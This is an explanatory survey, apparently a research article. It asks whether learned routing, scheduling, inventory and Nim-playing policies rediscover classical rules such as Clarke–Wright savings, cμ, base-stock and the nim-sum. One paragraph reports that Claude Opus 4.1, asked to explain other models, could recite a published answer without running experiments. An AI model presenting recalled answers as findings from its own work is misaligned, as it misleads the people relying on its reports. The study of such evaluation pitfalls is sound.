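The agreement figures cover only states the teacher reaches when it builds its own solutions, so they leave out the states the surrogate enters after making a different choice. The single-solution gaps include the effect of those later decisions. The search gaps are a weaker test of similarity, because many attempts can hide differences between policies.

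### What the programs compute

In the programs evolved for POMO, the priorities change as the tour progresses. Early on, several give extra points to cities that are isolated or far from the centre of the remaining ones. One program's early score is 1.5h + 0.5c − 4d, where h is the city's distance from that centre as a share of the largest such distance, c measures how far the move continues outwards, and d is the distance travelled to the city. Travelling an extra 0.1 lowers the score by 0.4, so if c is the same, h must be about 0.27 higher to compensate. The program therefore mostly picks nearby cities, with exceptions for outlying ones.

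Later in the tour, other programs estimate the distance covered by two or three more stops and the return to the start. Some also favour cities far from the start, which leaves closer ones for the final leg. The LEHD programs rely more on local distances and the distance added by inserting a city into the route. Duan and colleagues note that some of this difference may come from the inputs, because the POMO programs receive the share of the tour completed, while the LEHD programs receive only the remaining cities.

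Askari and colleagues found that POMO consistently travelled clockwise, but none of the 14 published summaries of its travelling-salesman programs mentions a clockwise bias. The summaries are condensed, so the code may contain one. If it doesn't, any clockwise bias in the surrogate must come from the router.

The vehicle-routing programs contain more recognisable textbook ideas. One sends the vehicle to customers in angular order around the depot. Another sends it to the nearest customer once it has left the depot. Over 200 problems, the surrogate tended to use rules about direction and outlying customers early in a route, rules about savings and demand in the middle, and rules about the return to the depot at the end.

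The savings rule dates from a 1964 paper by Clarke and Wright. According to INFORMS (2014), the professional society for operations research, the saving from serving customers i and j on one trip instead of two is

saving = distance(i, depot) + distance(depot, j) − distance(i, j).

Suppose a vehicle is at customer V, 10 km from the depot. Customer X is 3 km from V and 8 km from the depot, while customer Y is 4 km from V and 13 km from the depot. Separate trips to V and X take 20 + 16 = 36 km, and a combined trip takes 10 + 3 + 8 = 21 km, so the saving is 15 km. For V and Y, the saving is 10 + 13 − 4 = 19 km. The savings rule therefore ranks Y above X, even though X is closer to the vehicle, because going to Y now avoids a long trip from the depot later.

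The evolved programs use this formula only to rank candidates for the next stop, so they have recovered the savings calculation from the Clarke–Wright algorithm but not its procedure. In the full algorithm, as NEO, a research group at the University of Málaga, describes it, every customer starts with a separate route. The algorithm then ranks the savings for all pairs of customers and merges routes where feasible. It can join routes anywhere on the map, while POMO extends one route at a time.

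### Known rules with a trained router

The strongest evidence against plain rediscovery comes from a version of the surrogate with a fixed bank of expert-designed rules. Duan and colleagues trained only its router, which could still switch rules from one state to the next. Its single solutions were 6.6 to 24.0 per cent longer than the teachers', compared with 2.6 to 3.9 per cent for the evolved banks. For POMO on 100 cities, the gap was 16.0 per cent with the expert bank and 3.8 per cent with the evolved one.

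This counts against the idea that POMO simply switches between standard rules. It doesn't show that POMO uses new concepts, because evolution could also change the numbers inside the programs and the size of the bank. The expert rules might have done much better with different distance penalties or thresholds. Tuning those numbers while keeping each rule's form fixed would show how much of the gap the tuning explains.

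The router is also a large part of the surrogate. The version for POMO on 100 cities has about 845,000 weights, and its computations are no easier to read than the teacher's. If a bank contained one program for every possible choice, a strong enough router could copy any policy, and the programs would explain nothing. The poor results with expert banks show that the actual router can't make up for unsuitable programs. But the router is still important to performance. With one fixed bank of 14 programs, increasing it from one layer to two reduced the single-solution gap from 16.3 to 10.0 per cent.

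Shorter programs do nearly as well when the surrogate can search. Duan and colleagues limited each program to two basic quantities, such as distance and direction, with at most 15 statements and one branch. One of these programs just calculates −6 × distance + 1.5 × alignment with the current heading. For POMO, the total fell from 537 statements to 51, and the search gap rose from 0.03 to 0.58 per cent. For LEHD, the total fell from 419 statements to 49, and the gap rose from 0.17 to 0.33 per cent.

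These results suggest that good solutions don't require complicated code, but they don't show that 51 statements describe POMO. The study gives only search gaps for this comparison, and the short programs still depend on a neural router. The coding agents' single programs, which had 40 to 52 statements and no router, had search gaps of 3.9 to 4.6 per cent for POMO.

### Testing the explanation on the networks

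The programs affect the surrogate's decisions. In the POMO travelling-salesman surrogate, removing the program with the highest weight changed the next stop in 94 per cent of cases, while removing a random other program changed it in 0.6 per cent. This is unsurprising, since the surrogate calculates its choice from the programs, and it does not show whether the teacher depends on the same things.

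To test this, Duan and colleagues changed the problems and compared how the surrogate and teacher responded. In one test, they took a city that both had chosen and moved it closer to the centre of the remaining cities, keeping its distance from the current city the same. In the control, they moved the city equally far but no closer to the centre. They then measured how much less likely the city was to be chosen, relative to a rival city, in the test than in the control.

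The table converts their results into factors. A factor of 3 means the city's probability relative to its rival was three times lower, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| What the change weakened | Surrogate | Teacher | Teacher moved as predicted, % of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying position (POMO, cities) | 3.0 | 14,000 | 84 |
| Isolation (LEHD, cities) | 1.7 | 4.3 | 76 |
| Position on the way to the depot (POMO, customers) | 23 | 18,000 | 83 |
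| Demand nearby (POMO, customers) | 4.0 | 2.6 | 56 |

In all four tests, teacher and surrogate moved in the same direction on average. The huge differences in size are harder to interpret. Both teachers usually put nearly all their probability on one choice, so a modest change in their internal scores can multiply or divide a ratio by thousands. Two policies could rank the cities identically and still give very different factors.

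Counting how often the top choice changes avoids this problem. In the test of nearby demand, the surrogate switched its choice in 43 per cent of cases and its teacher, POMO, in 10 per cent. The surrogate therefore relies on nearby demand much more than POMO does, at least in the states selected for the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, warns that a readable stand-in may contain features that the original lacks, and the surrogate's reliance on nearby demand may be a mild example.

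The other three results are causal evidence that the teachers respond to roughly the right features of the map. But a good solver with a different method might respond the same way, because moving a city can change which next stop leads to the shortest tour. Running an exact solver on the same altered maps would show how much of the response comes from solving the problem well.

Surrogate and teacher differ much more on larger problems. On 500 cities, POMO's tours averaged 22.19 units and its surrogate's averaged 18.95, or 14.6 per cent shorter. In vehicle routing with 500 customers, the surrogate's solutions were 12.8 per cent shorter than POMO's. LEHD's surrogate was 4.9 per cent worse than LEHD on 500 cities. So the POMO surrogate behaves differently from POMO on large maps, even though they agree on 94 per cent of decisions at the training size.

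Duan and colleagues suggest that the surrogate does better because its programs depend less on problem size than POMO's embeddings do. Results in *Edge-aware Decoding for Neural Asymmetric Routing* (2026) also suggest that POMO adapts too closely to the problem size it is trained on. A POMO network trained on 100 cities for 210 rounds had a gap of 27.4 per cent on 1,000 cities. A version trained for 2,000 rounds did better on 100 and 200 cities, but its gap on 1,000 cities was 40.5 per cent.

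*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found a similar loss of fidelity in simplified versions of other neural networks. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, where they often did worse. The POMO surrogate does better than POMO, which is useful for finding short routes, but the difference is still an error when the surrogate is used to predict POMO's mistakes.

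A test with 100 cities in a thin diagonal band shows the value and limits of readable rules. A good tour goes out along one side and comes back along the other. Duan and colleagues saw that all 14 programs favoured nearby cities and none saved any for the return. They added programs and penalties to correct this, and the surrogate's gap fell from 24.2 to 7.0 per cent. Adding the same correction to POMO's output scores reduced its gap only from 38.2 to 36.9 per cent. Either POMO fails for additional reasons or adjusting its output is a poor way to fix the fault, so this test gives little evidence that the diagnosis applies to POMO.

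### Using a network to evolve a single rule

The maximum-cut programs that beat ECO-DQN came from the search described in *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (May 2026). In this search, a language model writes a complete program for solving the problem. The search runs the program, compares its choices with a trained network's in some of the states it reaches, and gives the differences to the language model as feedback. The search decides which programs to keep based on solution quality, speed and agreement with the network, but it chooses the final program by solution quality alone.

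The resulting program doesn't need a router or any other neural network, but it isn't meant to describe the teacher. On 50 cities, the evolved programs' tours averaged 6.50 units, 13 per cent longer than the 5.74 averaged by LEHD, the teacher. In the EPB study, the coding agents' single programs were 8 to 11 per cent worse than their teachers on the travelling salesman problem. These searches may have missed a better rule, but so far nobody has compressed either network's skill into one short program without a substantial loss.

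Advice from the network seems to help a little. In the travelling-salesman problem with 50 cities, removing it raised the average tour length from 6.50 to 6.61, while an existing method guided only by performance reached 6.55. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.06 to 0.16, and the researchers replaced one of their five runs with a rerun after seeing its result, so this comparison is weak evidence of a benefit. In job-shop scheduling, the task of ordering jobs on shared machines, removing the advice increased the average completion time by 2 per cent.

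On problems unlike those a network was trained on, a program can also do better than the network that guided it, as POMO's surrogate did on 500 cities. The evolved programs' routes were 18 per cent longer than LEHD's on random problems with 50 customers, but 2.6 per cent shorter on a standard collection of vehicle-routing problems.

### Do the textbook terms come from the network?

A language model trained on textbooks may describe any routing policy in textbook terms. EPB could have this problem because the language model proposes the strategies, writes the code and condenses the code into summaries. The prompt for the travelling-salesman problem begins by describing the model as an expert on it. If POMO used a quantity that nobody had named, the language model might approximate it with several familiar ones.

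Duan and colleagues tested whether their results depended on what the language model had already learned about the teacher networks, POMO and LEHD. When they removed both names and all background about the networks from the prompts, the solution gaps hardly changed, so the results probably don't depend on remembered descriptions of them. But the researchers acknowledge that the language model could still draw on what it had learned about savings, sweeps and nearest neighbours.

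*Teacher-Aware Evolution* prints two job-scheduling programs, one evolved with advice from a trained network and one without. Both base their main score on the work in a job up to and including the next operation, divided by the work remaining or a power of it. This ratio comes from a standard scheduling rule. Because it appears even without the network's advice, its presence in the advised program can't be evidence of what the network learned. The ratio may have come from the language model or from the starting programs that both searches shared.

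In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of other language models. It appeared to reproduce human experts' explanations fairly well, but it could recite the published answer for one task without running any experiments, and guess something close for another. It didn't rely only on memory, though, because its explanations became much less accurate when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with shuffled ones.

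EPB's programs must choose the next stop, which gives some protection against empty textbook descriptions. Before any evolution, banks written by a language model left single-solution gaps of 7.4 to 22.6 per cent, about as bad as the expert banks, so the teacher's feedback added information that the language model's first banks lacked. But the feedback could have adjusted textbook rules until they fitted, and a different set of rules might have fitted equally well.

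A program's name is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than its code. Duan and colleagues call the program with the score 1.5h + 0.5c − 4d "hull-sweep early", but the formula uses distance from the centre of the remaining cities and doesn't calculate a convex hull. When the cities form a long, thin group, a city on the hull near the middle of a long side can be close to the centre and score poorly, so someone who knew only the name would wrongly expect the program to visit it early.

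Unfamiliar code can also implement a familiar rule. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) studied programs that a language model had evolved to pack items into as few bins as possible. One program, for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100, had a list of 11 conditions. Herrmann and Pallez found that these amounted to two steps. If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, the program chooses roughly the fullest such bin. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. This combines two textbook rules, best fit and first fit, and avoids leaving gaps too small for another item.

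Researchers could test EPB directly by writing an artificial teacher's rule themselves and including a quantity that doesn't appear in textbooks. If the evolved programs recovered that quantity, the textbook terms in POMO's surrogate would be better evidence about POMO. Another check is to repeat the experiment, which Duan and colleagues did for POMO with three random seeds. Agreement was similar each time, with single-solution gaps of 3.6 to 5.1 per cent. They compared the runs by performance, so it's unclear whether the three banks contained the same rules.

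## Job scheduling and stock control: policies compared with priority and order-up-to rules

No theorem describes the best next stop on a delivery route, so Duan and colleagues had to infer POMO's rule from its choices. For simple versions of job scheduling and stock control, however, theorists have proved what form the best policy takes, and they know which changes to the problem make that form suboptimal. A trained policy can match a classical rule's performance or its choices, and researchers have seen each without the other.

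### Priority rules for waiting jobs

Suppose a 3-hour job and a 1-hour job are waiting for one machine. Shortest-job-first finishes them after 1 and 4 hours, an average of 2.5. The opposite order finishes them after 3 and 4 hours, an average of 3.5.

The cμ rule extends this to jobs with different waiting costs. The machine always runs the job with the highest c × μ, where c is the job's waiting cost per hour and μ is the rate at which the machine completes such jobs, or one divided by the average time they take. For example, a job that costs 2 an hour and takes 1 hour scores 2, so it goes before a job that costs 3 an hour and takes 2 hours, which scores 1.5. The total cost is 2×1 + 3×3 = 11 in that order and 3×2 + 2×3 = 12 in the opposite order.

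When all jobs are present at the start, swapping two adjacent jobs proves the rule. If job i runs just before job j, then j waits an extra t_i hours, at a cost of c_j × t_i. If j runs first, i waits an extra t_j hours, at a cost of c_i × t_j. Job i should go first whenever c_i/t_i is greater than c_j/t_j. This ratio is similar to Dantzig's value per unit of size, with machine time as the scarce resource.

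### DeepRM and the jobs it held back

Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a scheduler called DeepRM for a simulated computer cluster. Jobs arrive over time, each needs a share of two resources, and none can be interrupted once it starts. Four-fifths of the jobs run for 1 to 3 timesteps and the rest for 10 to 15. The goal is a low average slowdown, where a job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion divided by its running time.

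The network received the cluster's current bookings, the details of the first ten waiting jobs and a count of the others. It then chose a job to start, or none. The reward at each timestep was minus the sum of 1/T over all unfinished jobs, where T is a job's running time. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to minus the total slowdown, so the objective is clean.

With this reward, a job of length T incurs a penalty of 1/T per timestep and μ is also 1/T, so its cμ score is 1/T² and the rule becomes shortest-job-first. But the proof doesn't cover jobs that arrive later and cannot interrupt a running job. Suppose a job of length 10 is waiting for a free machine, and a job of length 1 will arrive one timestep later. Starting the long job immediately gives slowdowns of 1 for the long job and 10 for the short one. Holding the long job until the short one has finished gives slowdowns of 1.2 and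 1.

Mao and colleagues compared DeepRM with three rules. Shortest-job-first ranks jobs by length, Packer ranks them by how well their demands suit the free resources, and Tetris* combines both criteria. All three rules start as many jobs as will fit. The table gives results for a cluster receiving 130 per cent of the work it can handle.

| Policy | Average slowdown | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|
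| DeepRM, trained on slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, trained on completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest-job-first | 4.89 | 16.59 |
| Packer | 12.46 | 27.98 |

Each version of DeepRM beat all three rules on the measure it was trained for, so neither can simply have been following one of those rules.

To find the source of the advantage, Mao and colleagues recorded every job that DeepRM left waiting even though there was room for it. At 110 per cent load, this happened in 23.4 per cent of timesteps, and more than 99 per cent of the jobs held back were long. DeepRM gave short jobs a much lower slowdown than Tetris* did, and long jobs a higher one. The researchers conclude that DeepRM learned to keep resources free for short jobs that would arrive soon.

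The count has other possible explanations. A policy that starts short jobs promptly leaves mostly long ones in the queue, so long jobs would dominate the count even if DeepRM held jobs back at random. Choosing a job that doesn't fit also ends the timestep, so some of the waiting may be due to mistakes. Comparing the lengths of the held jobs with those of all queued jobs would address the first problem. Forcing DeepRM to start a job whenever one fits would show how much of its advantage comes from holding jobs back.

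Decima, a later scheduler, handles jobs made up of tasks that depend on one another. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) concludes that Decima's learned policies are flexible and efficient, but this conclusion doesn't identify the rule they follow.

### Queues that feed other queues

*Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dai and Gluzman, 2020) studies networks in which a job may need several servers in turn. In its smallest example, the criss-cross network, server 1 handles jobs of classes 1 and 3. Class 3 jobs then leave the network, while class 1 jobs join the queue for server 2. The goal is to minimize the average number of jobs in the network.

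A simple extension of the cμ rule would always serve class 3 first, because finishing a class 1 job only moves it to another queue. But server 2 could then run out of work while class 1 jobs pile up at server 1. A good policy for server 1 must therefore depend on the queue at server 2.

Dai and Gluzman trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The policies outperformed state-of-the-art heuristics under light and heavy loads, and they were near-optimal where the optimum could be computed. This is evidence that they perform about as well as the optimal policy, but not that they follow the same rule. The state of the criss-cross network consists of three queue lengths, so the rules could be compared directly by mapping which class each policy serves at each combination of lengths.

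The training algorithm also affects the outcome. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested variants of PPO on the criss-cross network, and one of them converged to a suboptimal policy under balanced heavy load. The experiment also did not allow servers to idle while they had jobs waiting, to keep the nearly random starting policy stable. The absence of needless idling therefore can't be attributed to training.

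### Ordering up to a level

A shop that restocks every day has to balance the cost of unsold goods against the profit it loses when the shelf is empty. Under a base-stock rule, also called an order-up-to rule, the shop sets a target stock level S. If it has y units, it orders the S − y units needed to reach the target, or nothing if y is already above S. On a graph of orders against stock, the line has slope −1 until stock reaches S, then stays at zero.

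If deliveries are immediate and demand has the same distribution every day, this rule is optimal. The best target satisfies

P(demand ≤ S) = u/(u + o),

where u is the loss from being one unit short and o is the cost of having one unit left over. If u is 4, o is 1 and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the target is 80. A shop with 30 units should order 50.

When deliveries take time but customers wait for out-of-stock items, a base-stock rule is still optimal, provided the shop counts everything in stock and on order, minus what it owes customers. No equally simple rule is optimal when customers leave instead of waiting.

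Suppose an order takes two days to arrive and customers want 5 units a day. Shop A has 10 units on the shelf. Shop B has none, but 10 will arrive tomorrow. If customers wait for stock, both shops will have nothing left by tomorrow evening. If customers leave instead, A will still sell out, but B will lose 5 sales today and have 5 units left tomorrow evening. B should therefore order less than A, although both have the same total in stock and on order. The best order depends on when each delivery will arrive, and the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the delay.

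Theorists have proved some general properties of the best ordering policy when unmet demand becomes lost sales. An extra unit in stock or on order never increases the best order quantity and reduces it by at most one unit. The most recently ordered units have the largest effect.

### Plotting what a network orders

Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues compared learned ordering policies with these theoretical results in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025). They trained one network on 40,000 simulated products with different prices, costs and demand patterns. The network received each product's current stock, prices, costs and last 32 demands, and they rewarded it for profit. Like Zuzic and colleagues, they calculated directly how each output affected the reward instead of using trial and error.

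With immediate deliveries and all inputs except stock held fixed, the network's orders for three random products, plotted against stock, formed almost perfect lines with slope −1. Across 1,000 products, the network's order-up-to targets were also close to the theoretical ones, especially for products with steady demand. The network earned an average of 4,548.95 per period, the same as a benchmark that estimated the demand distribution from the same 32 observations and applied the theoretical formula. A policy given the true distribution earned 4,567.58.

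Here both the cost and the rule match. Kong and colleagues' knapsack policies could store one fixed threshold, but this network had to compute a different target for each product and adjust it as new demands arrived.

The form of the rule was much easier to learn than the right targets. After training on only three products, the network produced what looked like an order-up-to policy, though not a good one. One likely reason is that sales and leftovers depend only on the sum of stock and order, so an extra unit in stock should reduce the order by one unit, whatever the target.

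When perishable goods last for two periods, the optimal policy is not a base-stock rule, because its orders fall by less than one unit for each extra unit in stock. The network's learned ordering curves had this property in the plotted examples. Although its policy was closer in form to the optimal one, the network earned 0.73 per cent less than the best base-stock policy, whose target Maggiar and colleagues had tuned separately for each test product.

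For real grocery sales, the formula is no longer optimal because it accounts for only one period ahead, so it can leave too much stock when demand is about to fall. The network earned 0.6 to 0.9 per cent more than a forecasting system combined with the formula. It held less stock, especially around Christmas, but because it did so throughout the year, different demand estimates may explain part of the gap.

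### Lost sales with delivery delays

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2018), Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues trained policies for lost-sales problems small enough to solve exactly. They used A3C, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of future costs. Average demand was 5 units per period, and each unit left over cost 1. The table gives each policy's optimality gap, the percentage by which its cost exceeds the optimum. "Capped base-stock" is a base-stock rule that also limits the size of each order.

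| Cost of a lost sale | Delay | Base-stock | Capped base-stock | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The trained policies beat the plain base-stock rule in five of the six problems, so they were not just following it. They did worse in all six than the capped rule, which needs only two numbers, a target and a cap. Training therefore failed to find a simple rule that would have earned a higher reward.

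These were also the best policies from about 250 training configurations per problem. Some other runs produced policies that never ordered anything or let stock grow without limit. *AI in Inventory Management* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical results of deep reinforcement learning as mixed so far.

With longer delays, the trained policy was a variant of a known rule. In theory, ordering the same amount every period becomes close to optimal as the delay grows. But if average demand is 5 and orders must be whole numbers, always ordering 5 builds up too much stock and always ordering 4 loses about a fifth of sales. The trained policy alternated between 4 and 5. Based on this, Gijsbrechts and colleagues wrote a rule that orders 4 or 5 at random, with tuned probabilities, and it matched the trained policy's cost.

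The network and the written rule may still order different amounts. The rule's order does not depend on the stock level, whereas the network might order 5 when stock is low and 4 when it is high. Counting how often the network orders each amount at each stock level would show whether its orders depend on stock.

Maggiar and colleagues tested networks on a stock-control problem in which customers don't wait for out-of-stock items, so the sale is lost. With delivery delays of two to seven periods, the networks earned 0.8 to 5.7 per cent more than a base-stock rule. The rule used stock targets that are optimal when customers do wait, which may explain some of the advantage. Maggiar and colleagues also plotted a network's orders for a delay of two periods. The plot had the general shape of an optimal policy, but in some places the order rose as stock increased, which never happens under an optimal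 policy. Stock levels in testing stayed within a small part of the plot, and Maggiar and colleagues suggest that the network had little opportunity or need to learn good decisions elsewhere.

### Two suppliers and the beer game

In dual sourcing, a shop can buy from a cheap, slow supplier or an expensive, fast one. If their delays differ by one period and customers wait for out-of-stock items, the best policy is to order from the fast supplier up to a lower stock target, then from the slow one up to a higher target. Maggiar and colleagues' network learned to order in very nearly this pattern and earned 0.36 per cent less than the optimal policy.

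When the delays differ by more than one period, no simple rule is optimal. In six such problems, Gijsbrechts and colleagues' trained policies came within 2 per cent of the lowest possible cost, but a hand-designed rule called capped dual index did better in all six.

In a third problem, a warehouse supplied ten retailers. Gijsbrechts and colleagues' network chose only the target levels, and a program placed the orders needed to reach them. In two tests, the resulting policies cost about 9 and 12 per cent less than base-stock rules with constant targets. The network did not rediscover the order-up-to form, because the researchers had supplied it.

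A subtler version of this problem appears in the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four players, from retailer to manufacturer, form a supply chain and place orders without sharing information. Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, trained a network to play one position alongside simulated teammates. The network chose a number x, which was added to the order that player had just received. If demand and costs are stable and everyone follows a base-stock rule, then after the first period each player passes on the order it receives. Always choosing x = 0 would therefore reproduce the rule's orders from then on.

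The reward was not entirely clean either. When only the retailer pays for shortages, the other players can minimize their own costs by ordering nothing. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues therefore adjusted the network's reward after each game to reflect the whole team's costs, using a weight they had to tune.

The network ordered near-optimally when its teammates followed base-stock rules, but this is weak evidence of rediscovery because the choice of actions made a base-stock rule so easy to express. When its teammates instead imitated typical human over- and under-reactions, the network did significantly better than a base-stock policy, which shows that it could depart from the rule when the rule was no longer a good choice.

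### Adding the known properties to training

Maggiar and colleagues also tried training with a penalty for violating the theoretical properties of the best lost-sales policy. For example, if an extra unit of stock increased the order, the penalty was proportional to the square of that increase. The penalty brought the maps of orders closer to the theory, but average reward changed by at most 0.26 per cent. The mistakes networks made without the penalty had barely lowered the reward under normal conditions, so training on reward alone did little to correct them.

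The mistakes mattered more in a test on sales data from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The training data covered 42 weeks of 2013 and did not include Christmas. The test data included several Christmases and the surge in demand after the April 2016 earthquake. For each training-set size, Maggiar and colleagues trained 200 policies with the penalty and 200 without it.

With 1,000 products in each training set, the median reward was almost the same with the penalty (2,199.62) as without it (2,198.36). But the mean reward without the penalty was about −735,000, because a few policies failed catastrophically. The means printed for the penalized policies are probably a copying error, since they are identical to the medians of the unpenalized ones, but the paper's histogram does show fewer very poor results with the penalty. With 10,000 products, the mean without the penalty was 2,232.40, so more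 varied training data largely prevented these failures.

In one of the failures, the earthquake pushed stock outside the range covered in training. The network then kept ordering although there was already far too much stock, which pushed stock further outside that range and led to more orders. A base-stock rule would have ordered nothing until stock fell below its target.

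## Nim: a simple winning rule that self-play did not find

The stock-control networks of Maggiar and colleagues sometimes broke the rules that theory prescribes, but this barely hurt their performance under normal conditions. In Nim, a two-player game, one wrong move can mean losing to a good opponent, and a short calculation identifies the right move whenever there is one. Training on wins and losses therefore strongly rewards finding the rule. In the most detailed attempt, though, the networks evaluated positions less accurately as the board grew, and with seven heaps their accuracy was close to chance.

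### The nim-sum

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. The players take turns to remove counters, at least one and as many as they like, but all from the same heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the winning rule in 1901. It uses the nim-sum, which comes from writing each heap in binary and marking every column that contains an odd number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

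| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the nim-sum is 010 in binary, or 2. The rule is to leave a nim-sum of zero. The only move that does this is cutting the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of ones in every column.

If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes some digits of one heap and makes those columns odd. If it isn't zero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column. Flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns makes every column even. This move is legal because the leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can therefore restore it after every reply, and since the empty board has a nim-sum of zero, that player takes the last counter.

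Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity check, so knowing only some of the heaps doesn't help determine it. Suppose no heap has more than 7 counters and one heap is hidden, with every size from 0 to 7 equally likely. If the visible heaps are 4 and 5, their nim-sum is 1, so the player to move is losing only if the hidden heap has 1 counter. The chance of that is 1 in 8, and the chance of losing would be the same for any other visible heaps. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, contrast this with chess and Go, where part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

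A network that accounts for all but one of the heaps is therefore hardly better than one that ignores the board, so training has no series of small improvements to follow. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, summarise a 2017 mathematical result about this. For random strings of n bits, the part of the training signal that depends on which function the network should learn has variance at most C/2ⁿ, where C is a constant. In the accompanying experiments with 30 bits, an ordinary feedforward network did no better than guessing.

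The choice of training examples can make parity much easier to learn. In another experiment, a network failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of 50 bits, but the same type of network succeeded when the strings had random lengths from 1 to 50. Nim games have a similar mixture, because every game ends with nearly empty boards.

### AlphaZero-style training

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero. Given only the rules of each game and starting from random play, it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Zhou and Riis wrote their own version for Nim.

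The program uses two networks, which may share some of their layers. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, P. The value network estimates the outcome for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, a tree search runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

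Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of that move so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position and c controls exploration. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and the search updates the averages of the moves that led there.

The second term directs the search towards moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. After 100 tries, with c = 1, an untried move with P = 0.5 gets a bonus of 5, while one with P = 0.01 gets 0.1. A good move with a very low probability may therefore go untried for a long time.

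The program then plays a game against itself, mostly choosing the move the search tried most often. Afterwards, training adjusts the policy network to match the search's choices and the value network to predict who won. Better networks should improve the search, which then produces better training data.

This cycle works only if the results give information about the positions. If a player loses a won game by mistake, every position before the mistake gets the wrong label. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) gives a formula for a simplified case in which each move has an independent chance ε of being a mistake that reverses the outcome. After L moves, the player who should have won does win with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^L/2. A random game with seven heaps lasts about 16 moves. If ε is 10 per cent, the player who should have won does so 51.4 per cent of the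 time, so the result gives almost no information about the opening. The formula exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a player in a lost position has no winning move to miss.

Much smaller amounts of noise can prevent a network from learning parity. In the 2023 experiments, some correct labels were deliberately replaced with wrong ones, and this impeded learning on 100-bit strings when more than 5 per cent of the labels were wrong.

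### Boards of five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis started with a board that had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added a heap of 11 and another of 13. Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The input had a 1 for each counter on the board, a 0 for each counter removed and a −1 between heaps. One shared layer with 128 units fed both the policy and the value output.

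They scored the value network by whether its output was positive in winning positions and negative in losing ones. The last column of the table gives the score for calling every position winning, calculated by counting the losing positions, which are those with a nim-sum of zero.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network correct | Always "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
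| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | a little over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis tested every position on the five-heap board and 10,000 random positions on each of the other boards. They treat 50 per cent as the score for guessing and 90 per cent as a sign of success. But only one position in ten is losing on the five-heap board, so a network that classified every position as winning would also score 90 per cent. Separate scores for winning and losing positions would show how much the network had learned. It had learned something, because it correctly gave the winning first move a strongly favourable value.

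With seven heaps, the value network scored nearly every position in the published example close to zero. It didn't learn to always output "winning" because the players alternate in self-play, so about half the positions in each game get the label "won" and half "lost". A network that can't tell them apart minimizes its average error by keeping its scores near zero, and the sign of each score is then arbitrary.

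Policy accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most probable move was a winning one, also fell as the board grew. It was far higher than random play would achieve with five heaps, but almost the same as random play with seven.

Zhou and Riis rated each new version of the program by playing it against all its predecessors. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six, and with seven it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. However, a version can beat its predecessors and still be far from correct play if they all play badly.

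### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis describe this gap by distinguishing two kinds of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, while an expert plays correctly in every position that could arise. A champion needn't be an expert, because good opening moves may keep the game in familiar positions.

They illustrate the difference with a board that has one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player should take the whole heap of 2, which leaves an even number of single counters. Every later move removes one counter, so neither player can make a mistake and the first player wins. A program can therefore become a champion on this board by memorising the opening move.

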